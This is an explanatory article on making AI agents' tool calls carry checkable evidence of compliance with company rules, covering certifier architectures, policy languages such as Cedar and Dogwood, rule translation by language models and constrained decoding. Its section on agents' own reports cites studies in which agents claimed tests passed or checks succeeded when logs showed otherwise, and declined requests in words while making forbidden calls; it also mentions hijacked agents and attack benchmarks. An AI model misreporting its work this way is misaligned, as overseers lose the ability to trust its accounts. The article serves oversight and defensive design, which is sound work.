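# AI agent actions that carry proof of compliance with rules: methods and open problems

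## What it means to prove that an action complies

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next one. Companies connect agents to payment systems, customer records and mail servers, and they set rules for that access, such as who may see which data, how much money the agent may send in a day and which step must come first. A company can require the agent to submit each action with evidence that the action satisfies those rules, which a separate program can check before the action runs. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe.

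As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a rule written in an agent's instructions cannot make the agent comply, because the agent may make a mistake or a malicious email may redirect it. A person could approve every action, but that defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it for any particular action. A check on the action itself avoids these difficulties, although it may establish only that the output is well formed.

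### From proposal to execution

The model's output text may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation, such as issuing a refund, with named arguments. A surrounding program runs the operation and adds the result to the model's next input. The trace is the ordered record of calls and results.

A gate is a program outside the model that checks a call after the model writes it and before the surrounding program runs it, when no money has moved and no record has changed. The call runs only if the check succeeds. If the check fails, the agent can receive the reason as an error message and try again, as a programmer does when a compiler rejects code. Checking before the call runs matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong address.

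Take an invented example. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that can confirm a customer's identity, read order data and issue refunds. The shop has four rules:

- R1: confirm the customer's identity before reading order data.
- R2: refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file.
- R3: refunds to one customer total at most 200 euros a day, fees included.
- R4: give goodwill refunds only for reasonable complaints.

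A program can check R2 by looking at a single call. To check R1, it also needs the order of the steps, and to check R3, it needs a record of everything the customer has already received that day. R4 depends on what counts as "reasonable", for which no formula exists.

### Four levels of validity

A refund call can be correct at one level and wrong at the next.

- Syntactic validity means that the output parses in the required language, here JSON, a common text format for structured data. Suppose the agent writes a refund call with every bracket and quotation mark in place, but gives the amount as the word "sixty" and names an order that does not exist. The call parses, and the shop still cannot use it.
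- Structural validity means that the parsed output has the required parts, of the right types, and that its references resolve. The agent now gives the amount as the number 60, names a real order and chooses the card that paid for it. However, the customer has already received 139 euros that day, fees included, and this refund carries a fee of 1.50 euros. The total comes to 200.50 euros, which breaks R3.
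- Formal compliance means that the action satisfies the specification (the rule written in a formal language), given the recorded facts and the model of what the tool does. The next day the agent refunds 60 euros for a returned lamp to a gift card. The identity check succeeded before the agent read the order, the gift card is on file and the total is far below 200 euros, so R1, R2 and R3 all hold. But the person in the chat is a thief who passed the identity check with stolen details and added the gift card to the account ten minutes earlier.
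- Substantive compliance means that the action does what the rule was meant to require, in the world as it is. A refund for the lamp to the customer who paid for it would reach this level.

The gift-card refund goes wrong in two places. The record of a confirmed identity is false, and R2 as written covers any gift card on file, although the shop presumably wanted the money to return to whoever paid. A better gate would not fix the wording of R2. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that their own system has the same limit, since enforcing a clause cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

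Authors use "structural" and "semantic" differently. Many use "structural" for conformance to a schema, which lists required fields and their types, whether or not the order number in a field exists. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) uses "semantic" for the set of traces that a policy permits. The policy as written defines that set, so "semantic" permissibility in this paper corresponds to formal compliance and does not cover the purpose behind the rule. The paper also describes a payment instruction that is well-formed, and may even match a local rule, although its approval is stale or the beneficiary's account has changed.

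### An agent's word and other evidence

Recent studies of agents' records give good reason not to accept an agent's own statement that it followed a rule, though this is the easiest assurance to obtain. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One report contains the sentence "All tests pass", but the log shows only file reads and text searches. In another, the agent claims to have pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contains no such command. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build web applications from designs, 73.0 percent of the recorded runs lack the page-by-page self-audit that the instructions require, and in 8.3 percent the agent claimed that a check had passed after it failed. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a model that declined a request in words while making the forbidden tool calls in the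 same reply.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measures the gap as the verbal compliance rate minus the actual compliance rate. The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model's text claims to follow the instructed procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which the tool-call log shows that it did. In the main experiment, six models each handled fifty files under four wordings of the request, with ten sessions per model for each wording. The procedure was to open every file individually, but a batch tool offered a shortcut. Under the default wording, the logs of all 60 sessions showed no file opened individually, although the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but took the shortcut in all ten of its sessions, a gap of 100 percentage points.

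Shin glosses the default wording as "check these files", and a score of zero means much less if the request did not clearly require reading each file individually. Other wordings changed the behaviour considerably. When the request included an urgent deadline, three of the six models opened every file individually. With an explicit ban on batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 also did so, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. In another experiment, removing the batch tool raised the average score from 0 to 74.7 percent, and a single correction message fixed all 30 default-wording sessions in which Shin tried it. The behaviour therefore seems to be a default that prompts and tools can shift. Shortcuts are probably not the only cause, since models also skipped the required masking of personal data in 96 percent of sessions on a task that offered no batch tool. On a task that asked them to record a reason for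 each decision, they complied 97 percent of the time.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its models are well behind those in use in October 2026. Shin presents the benchmark as the first to measure whether an AI system followed a user's procedure. *OctoBench* (January 2026) had already scored agents' recorded actions on 217 coding tasks with 7,098 yes-or-no checks, so Shin's benchmark is at most the first to compare a system's statements with its actions.

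Shin also tested whether people could detect the difference from the text alone. Nine non-expert raters judged 29 sessions without seeing the logs, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. In preliminary data, language models in the same role scored between 40 and 53 percent on average, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing. A theorem in the paper states that no observer of the text can recover the gap. Its proof assumes that the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Regardless of the theorem, someone who reads only the promise cannot distinguish two sessions that contain the same promise but different tool calls.

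Like a bare claim, an agent's explanation of why its action complies gives a program nothing to check. Liu Yanglet and colleagues imagine a trading agent that proposes a trade and says it is permissible because the agent certifies it. If such a statement counted as proof, an agent could make any action executable by adding a sentence. The refund agent might likewise write that it confirmed the customer's identity and that the day's total is below 200 euros. Both statements may be true, but a program cannot verify them from the explanation alone.

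A log is more useful, since it records operations, but it is usually available only after the event, and its value as evidence depends on who wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a constructed case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from the chat interface. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. Zhao concludes that the confirmation shows only that the interface logged a click under a user's account, and that the email contradicts the firm's claim, provided the server's records are complete. For a second email, the server's log for the relevant hour no longer exists. The verdict is "undecidable", since missing evidence does not count as compliance.

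For the refund agent, evidence would start with records that the agent did not write: an identity service entry timestamped before the agent first read order data, the payment record that names the original card, and the ledger of the day's refunds. A derivation would then show from these records that R1, R2 and R3 hold for this call. A certificate is evidence of this kind that is attached to the action and that a separate program can check.

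### Soundness, completeness and the work of finding a proof

A check is sound if it accepts only actions that satisfy the specification, and complete if it accepts every action that does. A check that blocks every refund is sound, and one that approves every refund is complete, so neither property is much use alone.

Real gates usually give up some completeness. Suppose the payment company announces its fee only after a refund, and the fee never exceeds 3 euros. A gate for R3 can reserve 3 euros for each fee. It will then never accept a refund that takes the customer over the limit, but it will block a refund of 198 euros whose fee would have been 1 euro. Liu Yanglet and colleagues require soundness and leave completeness optional. This is reasonable for payments because a member of staff can release a wrongly blocked refund in minutes, while money sent to the wrong person may never come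 back.

They also give a simple account of the cost. Let *g* be the share of the agent's proposals that break the policy, *m* the share that comply but fail to get a certificate, and *u* the share that break the policy and get one anyway. The share of proposals that may run is then

*y* = 1 − *g* − *m* + *u*.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 refunds, 10 of which break the rules. A sound gate blocks all 10 but also blocks 15 that comply, so 75 go through. If the gate wrongly certifies 2 of the 10, 77 go through, and about one in 39 of those breaks the rules. A shop that looked only at how many refunds went through would wrongly conclude that the faulty gate was better.

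A sound gate passes only actions that satisfy the specification according to the recorded facts. It would have passed the thief's gift-card refund, since every formal condition held.

Asking the agent for the proof makes sense because checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps or agreed assumptions by a fixed rule. A proof checker can verify the steps one at a time without any information about how they were found. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to checking a solved puzzle, and connect it to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

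Suppose the shop receives a single transfer of 1,173.20 euros and has to prove that it exactly covers some of a business customer's forty open invoices. Forty invoices allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a search may have to go through a great many of them. Once someone names the right invoices, adding them up is enough to check the answer. So the agent can do the search without being trusted, and a small trusted program can do the addition. This doesn't help with R3, since the gate can add up the day's refunds itself. It helps when a rule must hold for every possible response of a tool, or when many different plans could satisfy the same limit. Checking can still take a long time, because a proof may be very long even when each step is trivial.

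### Who proposes, who certifies and who executes

Liu Yanglet and colleagues build this division of labour into an architecture with three roles. A generating machine, here the agent, proposes a trace, which contains the intended steps and their supporting evidence, approvals and credentials. A certifier compares the proposal with the policy and returns a certificate, a rejection or an escalation to a human reviewer or a stronger certifier. An executor carries out the proposal only if a certificate exists. The certifier may be a policy engine, a proof checker or a person, and it may run on the same computer as the agent. The agent may supply the proof itself, as long as the certifier verifies it independently.

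Their safety theorem uses two sets of traces, the set *P* that the policy permits and the set *C* that the certifier certifies. It assumes that certification is sound, meaning that *C* is contained in *P*, and that the executor runs only traces in *C*. Every trace that the executor runs is therefore in *P*.

The argument does not depend on how the agent behaves, so the result covers a careless or hijacked agent as well as a reliable one. The argument is short, but almost all the difficulty lies in justifying its two assumptions. Somebody has to show that the certifier is sound for the actual policy, and that no action can take effect without passing through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. *No Certificate, No Execution* is a position paper that offers the framework as a formal interface rather than a finished verification system.

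The theorem also covers only the proposal, and a tool may do something different. The payment service might charge a higher fee than the certificate assumed, or process the same refund twice. The paper therefore adds a conformance assumption that either the executed trace matches the certified one closely enough to remain permissible, or the executor halts, rolls back or escalates before anything irreversible happens. Under this further assumption, the executed trace is permissible too. This is a demanding requirement for the shop, since a payment already sent cannot always be rolled back.

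### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden trace

The trace is certified instead of the single action because actions that are each permitted can together break a rule. Liu Yanglet and colleagues construct a policy for a protected database that permits any single query by an authenticated user but allows at most five queries within a time window. A user who makes six queries in the window violates the policy, but a check that looks at each query alone will pass all six.

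An agent can also break R3 through actions that each comply on their own. Three refunds of 80 euros are each well under the limit of 200, but together they come to 240 before fees. Under R1, the agent may confirm an identity and read order data, but it breaks the rule if it reads the data before confirming the identity. In a long task, the certifier can work without the whole plan by checking the trace so far, together with the next call, each time the agent is about to do something irreversible.

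In this formulation, a certifier can certify only those properties of a trace that its memory can distinguish. R1 needs only one bit per session, to record whether the identity check has succeeded. The query budget needs a counter and the times of recent queries. R3 needs a running total for each customer and each day. The total must persist across conversations, because otherwise a customer could get a new 200-euro allowance by closing the chat and opening another.

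## Writing the rules in a form a machine can check

A certifier compares an action with a specification, but most companies have only documents written for people. The shop would first collect every text that binds the agent: its instructions, the refund policy, the staff handbook and the tool descriptions. It would then separate the rules a program could decide from those that call for judgement, list the facts each rule depends on and choose a formal language. After that, it would translate the rules, test the result and get approval from whoever is responsible for the policy. An error at any of these steps can reach the gate, which enforces whatever specification it receives.

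### The shop's rules as formulas

R1 requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before reading order data. Over a trace *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ it becomes:

for every *i*, if *e*ᵢ reads an order of customer *c*, there is a *j* < *i* such that *e*ⱼ is an identity check that returned "confirmed" for *c*.

The English sentence does not specify whether both steps must concern the same customer. Without the repeated *c*, the rule would allow the agent to confirm one person's identity and then read everybody's orders. The rule depends on the result of each identity check, the owner of each order and the sequence of events.

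R2 concerns a single call, a refund for order *o* to destination *d*:

*d* = paidWith(*o*) or *d* ∈ giftCards(owner(*o*)).

The values come from the payment records and the customer's account. If a customer paid for an order with two cards, "the original payment method" has no single value, and the shop must decide how to handle that case before anyone can write the function.

For R3, let *S*(*c*, *t*) be the total that customer *c* has already received on day *t*, fees included. A new refund of amount *a* with fee *f* may run if

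*S*(*c*, *t*) + *a* + *f* ≤ 200.

The gate reserves the maximum fee, so *f* = 3. The shop must also decide which time zone determines the day and whether two accounts with the same name and address belong to one customer.

R4 can also be written as a well-formed formula, goodwill(*x*) → reasonable(complaint(*x*)), but no program can evaluate it because no record in the shop holds a value for "reasonable". The shop could define a reasonable complaint as, say, one made within 30 days of delivery about a product worth less than 50 euros. The gate could then decide every case, but it would be enforcing a different rule, and would reject a fair complaint made on day 31 and accept an absurd one made on day 2. Alternatively, a member of staff could enter the verdict as a fact, but the gate's check would then show only that somebody approved the refund.

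### What the languages can express

The rules must be written in a language that lets the gate check within milliseconds whether a single call complies. The shop also wants to answer questions about all possible calls, such as whether any refund could reach a card that does not belong to the customer. More expressive languages usually make such general questions harder to answer automatically.

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is deliberately narrow. Its rules permit or forbid an action depending on who performs it, what it affects and the attributes of both. A request passes if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. R2 fits easily:

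```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.destination == resource.paidWith ||
  resource.owner.giftCards.contains(context.destination)
};
```

Cedar's validator checks rules against a schema that lists the attributes that exist, so it rejects a rule with a misspelled attribute. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. For the part of Cedar that it supports, the tool can decide whether a policy permits anything, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether one permits only requests that the other also permits. If that last check fails, the tool returns a concrete request as a counterexample. Its answers cover every request that the schema allows. AWS gives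 this kind of analysis as a reason for using Cedar on AgentCore, its platform for agents.

Cedar is stateless, so it considers only the current request. It can express a rule that blocks refunds above 1,000 dollars, which is the example Amazon used to introduce its policy service, but not a limit on the total of several refunds. For R1 and R3, another program would have to track the identity check and the day's total and supply both as attributes. The shop would then have to trust that program as much as the policy.

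Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, adds rules about what the agent has already done, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. In Dogwood, R1 might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_order", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"confirm_identity"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
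    output.customerId: context.input.customerId,
    output.confirmed: true
  }
};
```

The last condition is easy to forget, but without it a failed identity check would unlock the order data. The policy engine records a response whenever a tool returns successfully, even when the identity service returns "no match". The shop also needs a plain rule that permits the identity check itself. Otherwise the engine, which denies by default, blocks the check and the orders stay locked.

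R3 is harder. A budget example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* adds up the amounts of recent transfers and forbids the next one once the sum reaches a threshold. Such a policy can add only what the agent enters in the call, so the shop would have to allow 3 euros per refund for fees. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back at most 24 hours. This window is strict enough for a daily limit, except on the 25-hour day when the clocks go back, but it would also block some morning refunds because of refunds the evening before. More seriously, the history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. R3 therefore still needs a total from the shop's ledger, which covers all of a customer's conversations.

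Datalog derives new facts from known ones. A rule such as `may_read(A, O) :- confirmed(A, C), owner(O, C)` lets session A read order O if A has confirmed customer C and C owns O. Rules can refer to themselves, which is useful for following long chains, for example to find all the documents that directly or indirectly influenced an email. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares its system with FORGE, which keeps a graph of such dependencies and enforces Datalog rules over it. Evaluating plain Datalog on a finite set of facts always terminates, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether two sets of self-referring rules are equivalent. Sums such as the one in R3 also require an extension of the language.

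In Lean, a programming language with a proof checker, the shop could state all three formulas directly. It could also state and try to prove that no sequence of calls accepted by the gate takes a customer over 200 euros in a day. Lean checks a finished proof automatically, but somebody has to find the proof, because no algorithm can settle every statement that Lean can express. If the shop's assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) considered languages of this kind too verbose for agent policies and chose Cedar. For the shop, Cedar with a trustworthy daily total would probably be enough, and Dogwood would save it some bookkeeping for R1.

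### How accurately models translate rules

Translating a handbook by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers and companies increasingly use language models to do it, which is called autoformalization. AWS offers this for Dogwood and describes it in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, translated 714 policy sentences from the requirements documents of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. They used a US standard that stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and permissions. For each sentence, an LLM fills in a template with fields for the user, the action, the resource and any condition, and notes whether the sentence permits, requires or forbids the action. A compiler with fixed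 rules then builds the graph from the templates.

When the model wrote ordinary JSON, 32 of the 714 outputs failed to compile. Of these, 26 had a part missing, such as an obligation without a response, or a part of the wrong kind, and six contained fields that the template does not have. When a grammar restricted the model to the template, all 714 compiled. The grammar did not improve the model's reading of the sentences, however, as the share of outputs that exactly matched a human annotator's rules rose only from 44.1 to 44.5 percent.

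Exact match is a harsh measure because two careful people can write the same rule differently. The researchers also checked every output against its source sentence, with help from a language model and without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7 percent of the outputs faithful and found errors in 31 outputs. "Faithful" includes outputs with a minor problem, such as a resource name that is too general, and only 77.0 percent had no problem. Many minor problems are harmless, but in access control a name that is too general can give access to more data than the sentence allows. The share of translations that are safe to enforce is probably between 77.0 and 95.7 percent.

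A correctly translated rule can still lose its conditions when it is exported for enforcement, because the Policy Machine, the program that enforces these graphs, cannot check them. The first export kept the conditions only as comments, so 98 of 715 permissions applied at all times. For example, a right that should end when course registration closes would never end. A stricter export omits conditional permissions and leaves them to the application. The Policy Machine gave the expected decision on all 390 test requests with either export, even though it granted 23 requests under the first that it denied under the second. Habib and colleagues derived the expected decisions from the compiled rules, so the perfect score confirms only that the Policy Machine follows those rules, not that they match the original sentences. The template also cannot express quantities, which rules out R3.

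Vatsa and colleagues had a known correct policy for each of 200 cases, so they could use the solver to test whether a model's policy was equivalent to it. A model that wrote Cedar directly from the requirements produced an equivalent policy in 132 cases, and the same model working within AutoCedar did so in 178. AutoCedar first builds a target made of floors (requests that the policy must permit) and ceilings (limits that it must not exceed). A program assembles both from small conditions that a reviewer has approved one at a time. The model then writes a policy, and the solver compares it with the target. If the policy fails, the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen it, along with a counterexample if there is one.

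Of the 200 runs, 197 finished. All 197 policies passed every check, but 19 were wrong. In all 19 cases, the error was already in the target. Sixteen targets required access that the correct policy denies, two prohibited access that it permits, and one did both. The evaluation did not include human reviewers, who might have noticed some of these errors. But real documents would probably cause more errors, because a language model wrote the requirement texts from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than an ordinary handbook.

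The choice of vocabulary also affects the result. For three sets of existing requirements, each method had to invent its own schema. On the health-record requirements, direct generation chose generic resources and broad actions, so its schema could express 189 of 208 test requests. However, its policy decided only 51 of them correctly. AutoCedar's schema could express 181, and its policy decided 179 correctly.

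### Conflicts, deadlocks and rules that never apply

A program can detect some defects without knowing what the rules are for. Suppose the shop's handbook permits gift-card refunds only for orders above 100 euros, while a fraud notice forbids them above 50. A Cedar policy with both rules runs without an error, but the agent can never refund to a gift card because forbid rules override permit rules. AutoCedar checks for such contradictions before it writes the policy, using the solver to test whether all the conditions for a permitted kind of access can hold together. If they cannot, it deletes conditions one at a time to find a minimal conflicting set. It also rejects any single condition that permits nothing or everything.

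The test finds only complete contradictions. If the handbook permitted gift-card refunds for every order, the two texts would still conflict for orders above 50 euros, but the solver would report no problem because the conditions could all be true at once for a cheaper order.

Yu and colleagues measured how often such defects occur. They compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, into NOMOS rules. Each rule blocks certain tools either while a condition from a fixed vocabulary holds or until it holds. A person first prepared the vocabulary and tables of the tools that can satisfy each condition and the arguments that each condition reads. A language model then proposed rules in five passes, and a program checked every candidate against the tables and the list of tools. This check takes milliseconds and needs no solver.

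| Defect in a candidate rule | Effect if enforced | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Nobody can ever authenticate | 0 | 4 |
| It demands confirmation for a read-only tool | The customer must approve a flight lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Its condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | The tool stays blocked | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy its condition | The tool stays blocked | 5 | 0 |
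| It covers all tools and the program cannot narrow it | Unrelated tools may stop working | 11 | 2 |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until authentication had succeeded. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two. In total it repaired or rejected 29 candidate rules for airline and 7 for retail. After it merged duplicates and dropped rules that too few passes had proposed, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. The checks were still needed with a stronger model, because six of 91 candidates from a frontier model read an argument that their tool does not have.

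In live runs, the remaining rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. Yu and colleagues scored the calls against their own reference encoding of the policies, so an error in that encoding would not appear in the figures. The check for deadlocks, in which a rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it, also covers each rule separately. The researchers built a file of two rules, one blocking the tool that the other needs, and it loaded without an error or warning.

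The harm from a rule that never applies is easy to miss. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, one NOMOS condition reads an argument called "recipient", so a ban that uses the condition never takes effect on tools without that argument. On the benchmark's Slack tasks, the program replaced the condition with a broader one. The agent then carried out none of the 105 attacks, down from 15, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

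### Testing what a rule means

A rule can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a music app in which a band's members may download the tracks of its new album. One possible translation gives each user a role and permits downloads by anyone with the role "band member". This rule has no type errors or contradictions, and it neither permits nor blocks everything, but it lets members of any other band download the album. All later checks rely on the same list of roles, so none can expose the mistake.

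Back-translation checks a rule against the sentence it was translated from. In the system of Habib and colleagues, a program writes each rule as an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original sentence states that rule. The researchers inserted 120 errors in which a permission named a broader resource than its sentence did. Back-translation found 109 of them, while checks on the graph's structure found 11. On the system's own translations, back-translation and five simple automatic checks together sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person for review. Those 75 sentences contained 26 of the 31 translation errors.

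In three of the five errors that went undetected, the rule had lost a condition. Such a rule is still worded so much like its source that the judge is likely to accept it. A judge from another model family found 24 of the 31 errors, and the two judges together missed only four. For R2, though, back-translation would return the shop's own sentence. That sentence contains the gap that let the thief use a gift card, so comparing the rule with its source cannot reveal the gap.

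Replaying recorded calls tests a rule against evidence from outside the text. A telecom policy studied by Yu and colleagues requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. Their compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed the static checks. The researchers then ran it over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition, attached to the tool that resumes a phone line, blocked none of 44 calls.

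Replay is good at finding rules that refuse too much, but it misses rules that are too weak, because they refuse nothing. NOMOS also raises a warning only when a rule refuses at least 90 percent of such calls to a tool, so it can miss smaller errors. Replay did not flag its airline rule against modifying basic-economy flights, although the rule covers more than the policy does.

Testing a policy on recorded agent runs requires ordinary runs as well as attacks. Mondl and colleagues had a model translate an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar. Cedar's own tools checked the result for syntax errors, conflicts and empty rules, and another model judged its meaning. The researchers then replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for such agents. The policy blocked all 99 adversarial runs that contained an attempt to write to a record, but it also blocked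 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained one, so it scored about the same as a policy that refused every write would have.

Many of these refusals may be correct. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before any write, and the recorded agents had evidently not done so. A live agent could respond to the refusal by asking for confirmation, which a recorded agent cannot do. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure how much of the policy their translation enforces and leave open how much work an agent could still complete under it. The 99 blocked runs include every adversarial run with at least one write request, so the figure is not a count of unsafe writes.

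A solver can generate counterexamples without old logs. When Vatsa and colleagues removed a ban on downloading embargoed tracks from the album policy, the solver constructed a request that should have failed, in which a producer outside the band downloads an embargoed track. The solver could do this because the target still contained the ban. If the policy and target share an error, as in the 19 wrong policies, comparing them does not reveal it. A person can also review generated requests that the policy permits and judge whether it should permit them. For R2, a useful example would be a refund to a gift card that the customer added ten minutes earlier.

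### Drafting and approval in AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, a service available in preview since December 2026, combines drafting, testing and deploying rules. As Pogorelec reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a team selects business data, procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. Greenlight installs approved rules in AgentCore's gateway or in an open-source sandbox, where the agent cannot alter them. It can later propose updates based on records of the agent's recent activity.

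According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that the service's logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice, who also speaks for AWS, makes the narrower claim that the proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. The translation experiments support the narrower claim, because a model can misread a sentence before the solver receives a formula. Drafting rules from logs adds another risk, because if the agent has skipped the identity check for months, a rule inferred from its behaviour may permit it to keep skipping the check.

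A related AWS service, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a model's text answers with a formal policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. When a saved test fails, the service can draft a correction and try it on the other tests. HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a review screen that lists the changed rules and their effect on every test before a person accepts or discards the changes. This protects against a correction that breaks another rule, as long as someone has written a test for that rule.

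At the shop, the approval should come from somebody who knows why each rule exists. A payments manager who reads R2 beside a list of past refunds it permits might notice that several went to gift cards added the same day. The manager can see this only if the shop records when customers add cards. If it does not, it has to start doing so before anybody can write a better R2.

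## Restricting the format of what the model can write

Once the shop has formal rules, it can apply some of them while the agent is writing a call. Constrained decoding does this by excluding, at each step, the tokens that would break the required format. It can guarantee that a refund call parses and has the required fields before the call reaches the gate. It does not guarantee that the agent chooses the right refund, and the restriction can even make a wrong choice more likely.

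### The masking algorithm

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks the next token according to these probabilities.

Constrained decoding adds a step before each token is picked. An incremental parser, which reads the output as it grows, marks every token that can still lead to a valid output. As Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2*, the software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so their probability becomes zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, picks a token and passes it to the parser. These steps repeat until the model produces an end marker, which the parser permits only after a complete valid output.

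Let *L* be the set of valid outputs and Pref(*L*) the set of all beginnings of valid outputs. If *p*(*x* | *s*) is the model's probability for token *x* after text *s*, the masked probability is

*q*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*x* | *s*) / *Z*(*s*) if *sx* ∈ Pref(*L*), and 0 otherwise,

where *Z*(*s*) is the total probability of the tokens that remain.

Suppose the refund agent is about to fill in the destination field, and the format allows only a card or a gift card. For simplicity, each destination is a single token.

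| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `paypal` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `card` | 0.30 | 0.857 |
| `gift_card` | 0.05 | 0.143 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 |

Here *Z* is 0.35, so the card's new probability is 0.30 / 0.35, still six times the gift card's. PayPal had been the most probable destination, perhaps because the customer had asked for the money there, but the finished call does not record this. The agent might have done better to explain that the shop cannot refund to PayPal.

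The algorithm needs the probability of every token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) therefore ruled out commercial services such as OpenAI's, which did not reveal these probabilities. Providers have since built the method into their own services, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *JSONSchemaBench*. A shop that uses one of these services has to trust the provider's implementation.

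### Regular expressions, grammars and schemas

The parser needs a definition of valid output. The simplest kind is a regular expression, a pattern such as `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}` for a date. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can check whether text matches the pattern. Each state determines which characters may come next. A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to count how many are still open, and that number has no limit.

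A context-free grammar handles nesting with rules that can refer to themselves. In JSON, for example, a value may be a list, and a list contains values. The parser keeps a stack of the structures it has opened but not yet closed.

Most developers write neither of these by hand. They write a schema in a standard notation called JSON Schema, and an engine translates it into a pattern or grammar. A schema for the shop's refund call might be:

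```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "maximum": 200},
    "destination": {"enum": ["card", "gift_card"]}
  },
  "required": ["order", "amount", "destination"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An engine can also enforce JSON's general grammar without a schema. This guarantees only valid syntax, so the agent could still write an empty object or give the amount in words, both of which the schema rules out. But the schema cannot ensure that the order exists, that `card` means the card used to pay (R2) or that the day's total stays within the limit (R3), because a fixed grammar does not include earlier calls or the shop's records.

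An agent with many tools needs a different schema for each. Li and colleagues let the agent write freely until it begins a tool call. The tool's name then determines the schema for the arguments, and the agent can write freely again after the call. The agent can therefore work out what to do in ordinary sentences before the restriction starts.

### Matching tokens to grammar symbols

Grammars and language models divide text differently. A grammar for JSON works with symbols such as a quotation mark, a field name or a comma. A model's tokens reflect which character sequences are common, so one token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the next opening quotation mark, while `gift_card` may take three tokens. The engine must check whether each token fits the grammar, even when the token ends partway through a symbol or spans several. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained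 Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), the soundness of the method depends on aligning tokens with symbols correctly.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language of logical formulas. After the model has written `(bv`, the parser has registered only the opening bracket, because no operator is complete yet. The lexer, which groups characters into symbols, has already narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. An engine that ignored the lexer could not determine which letters may come next.

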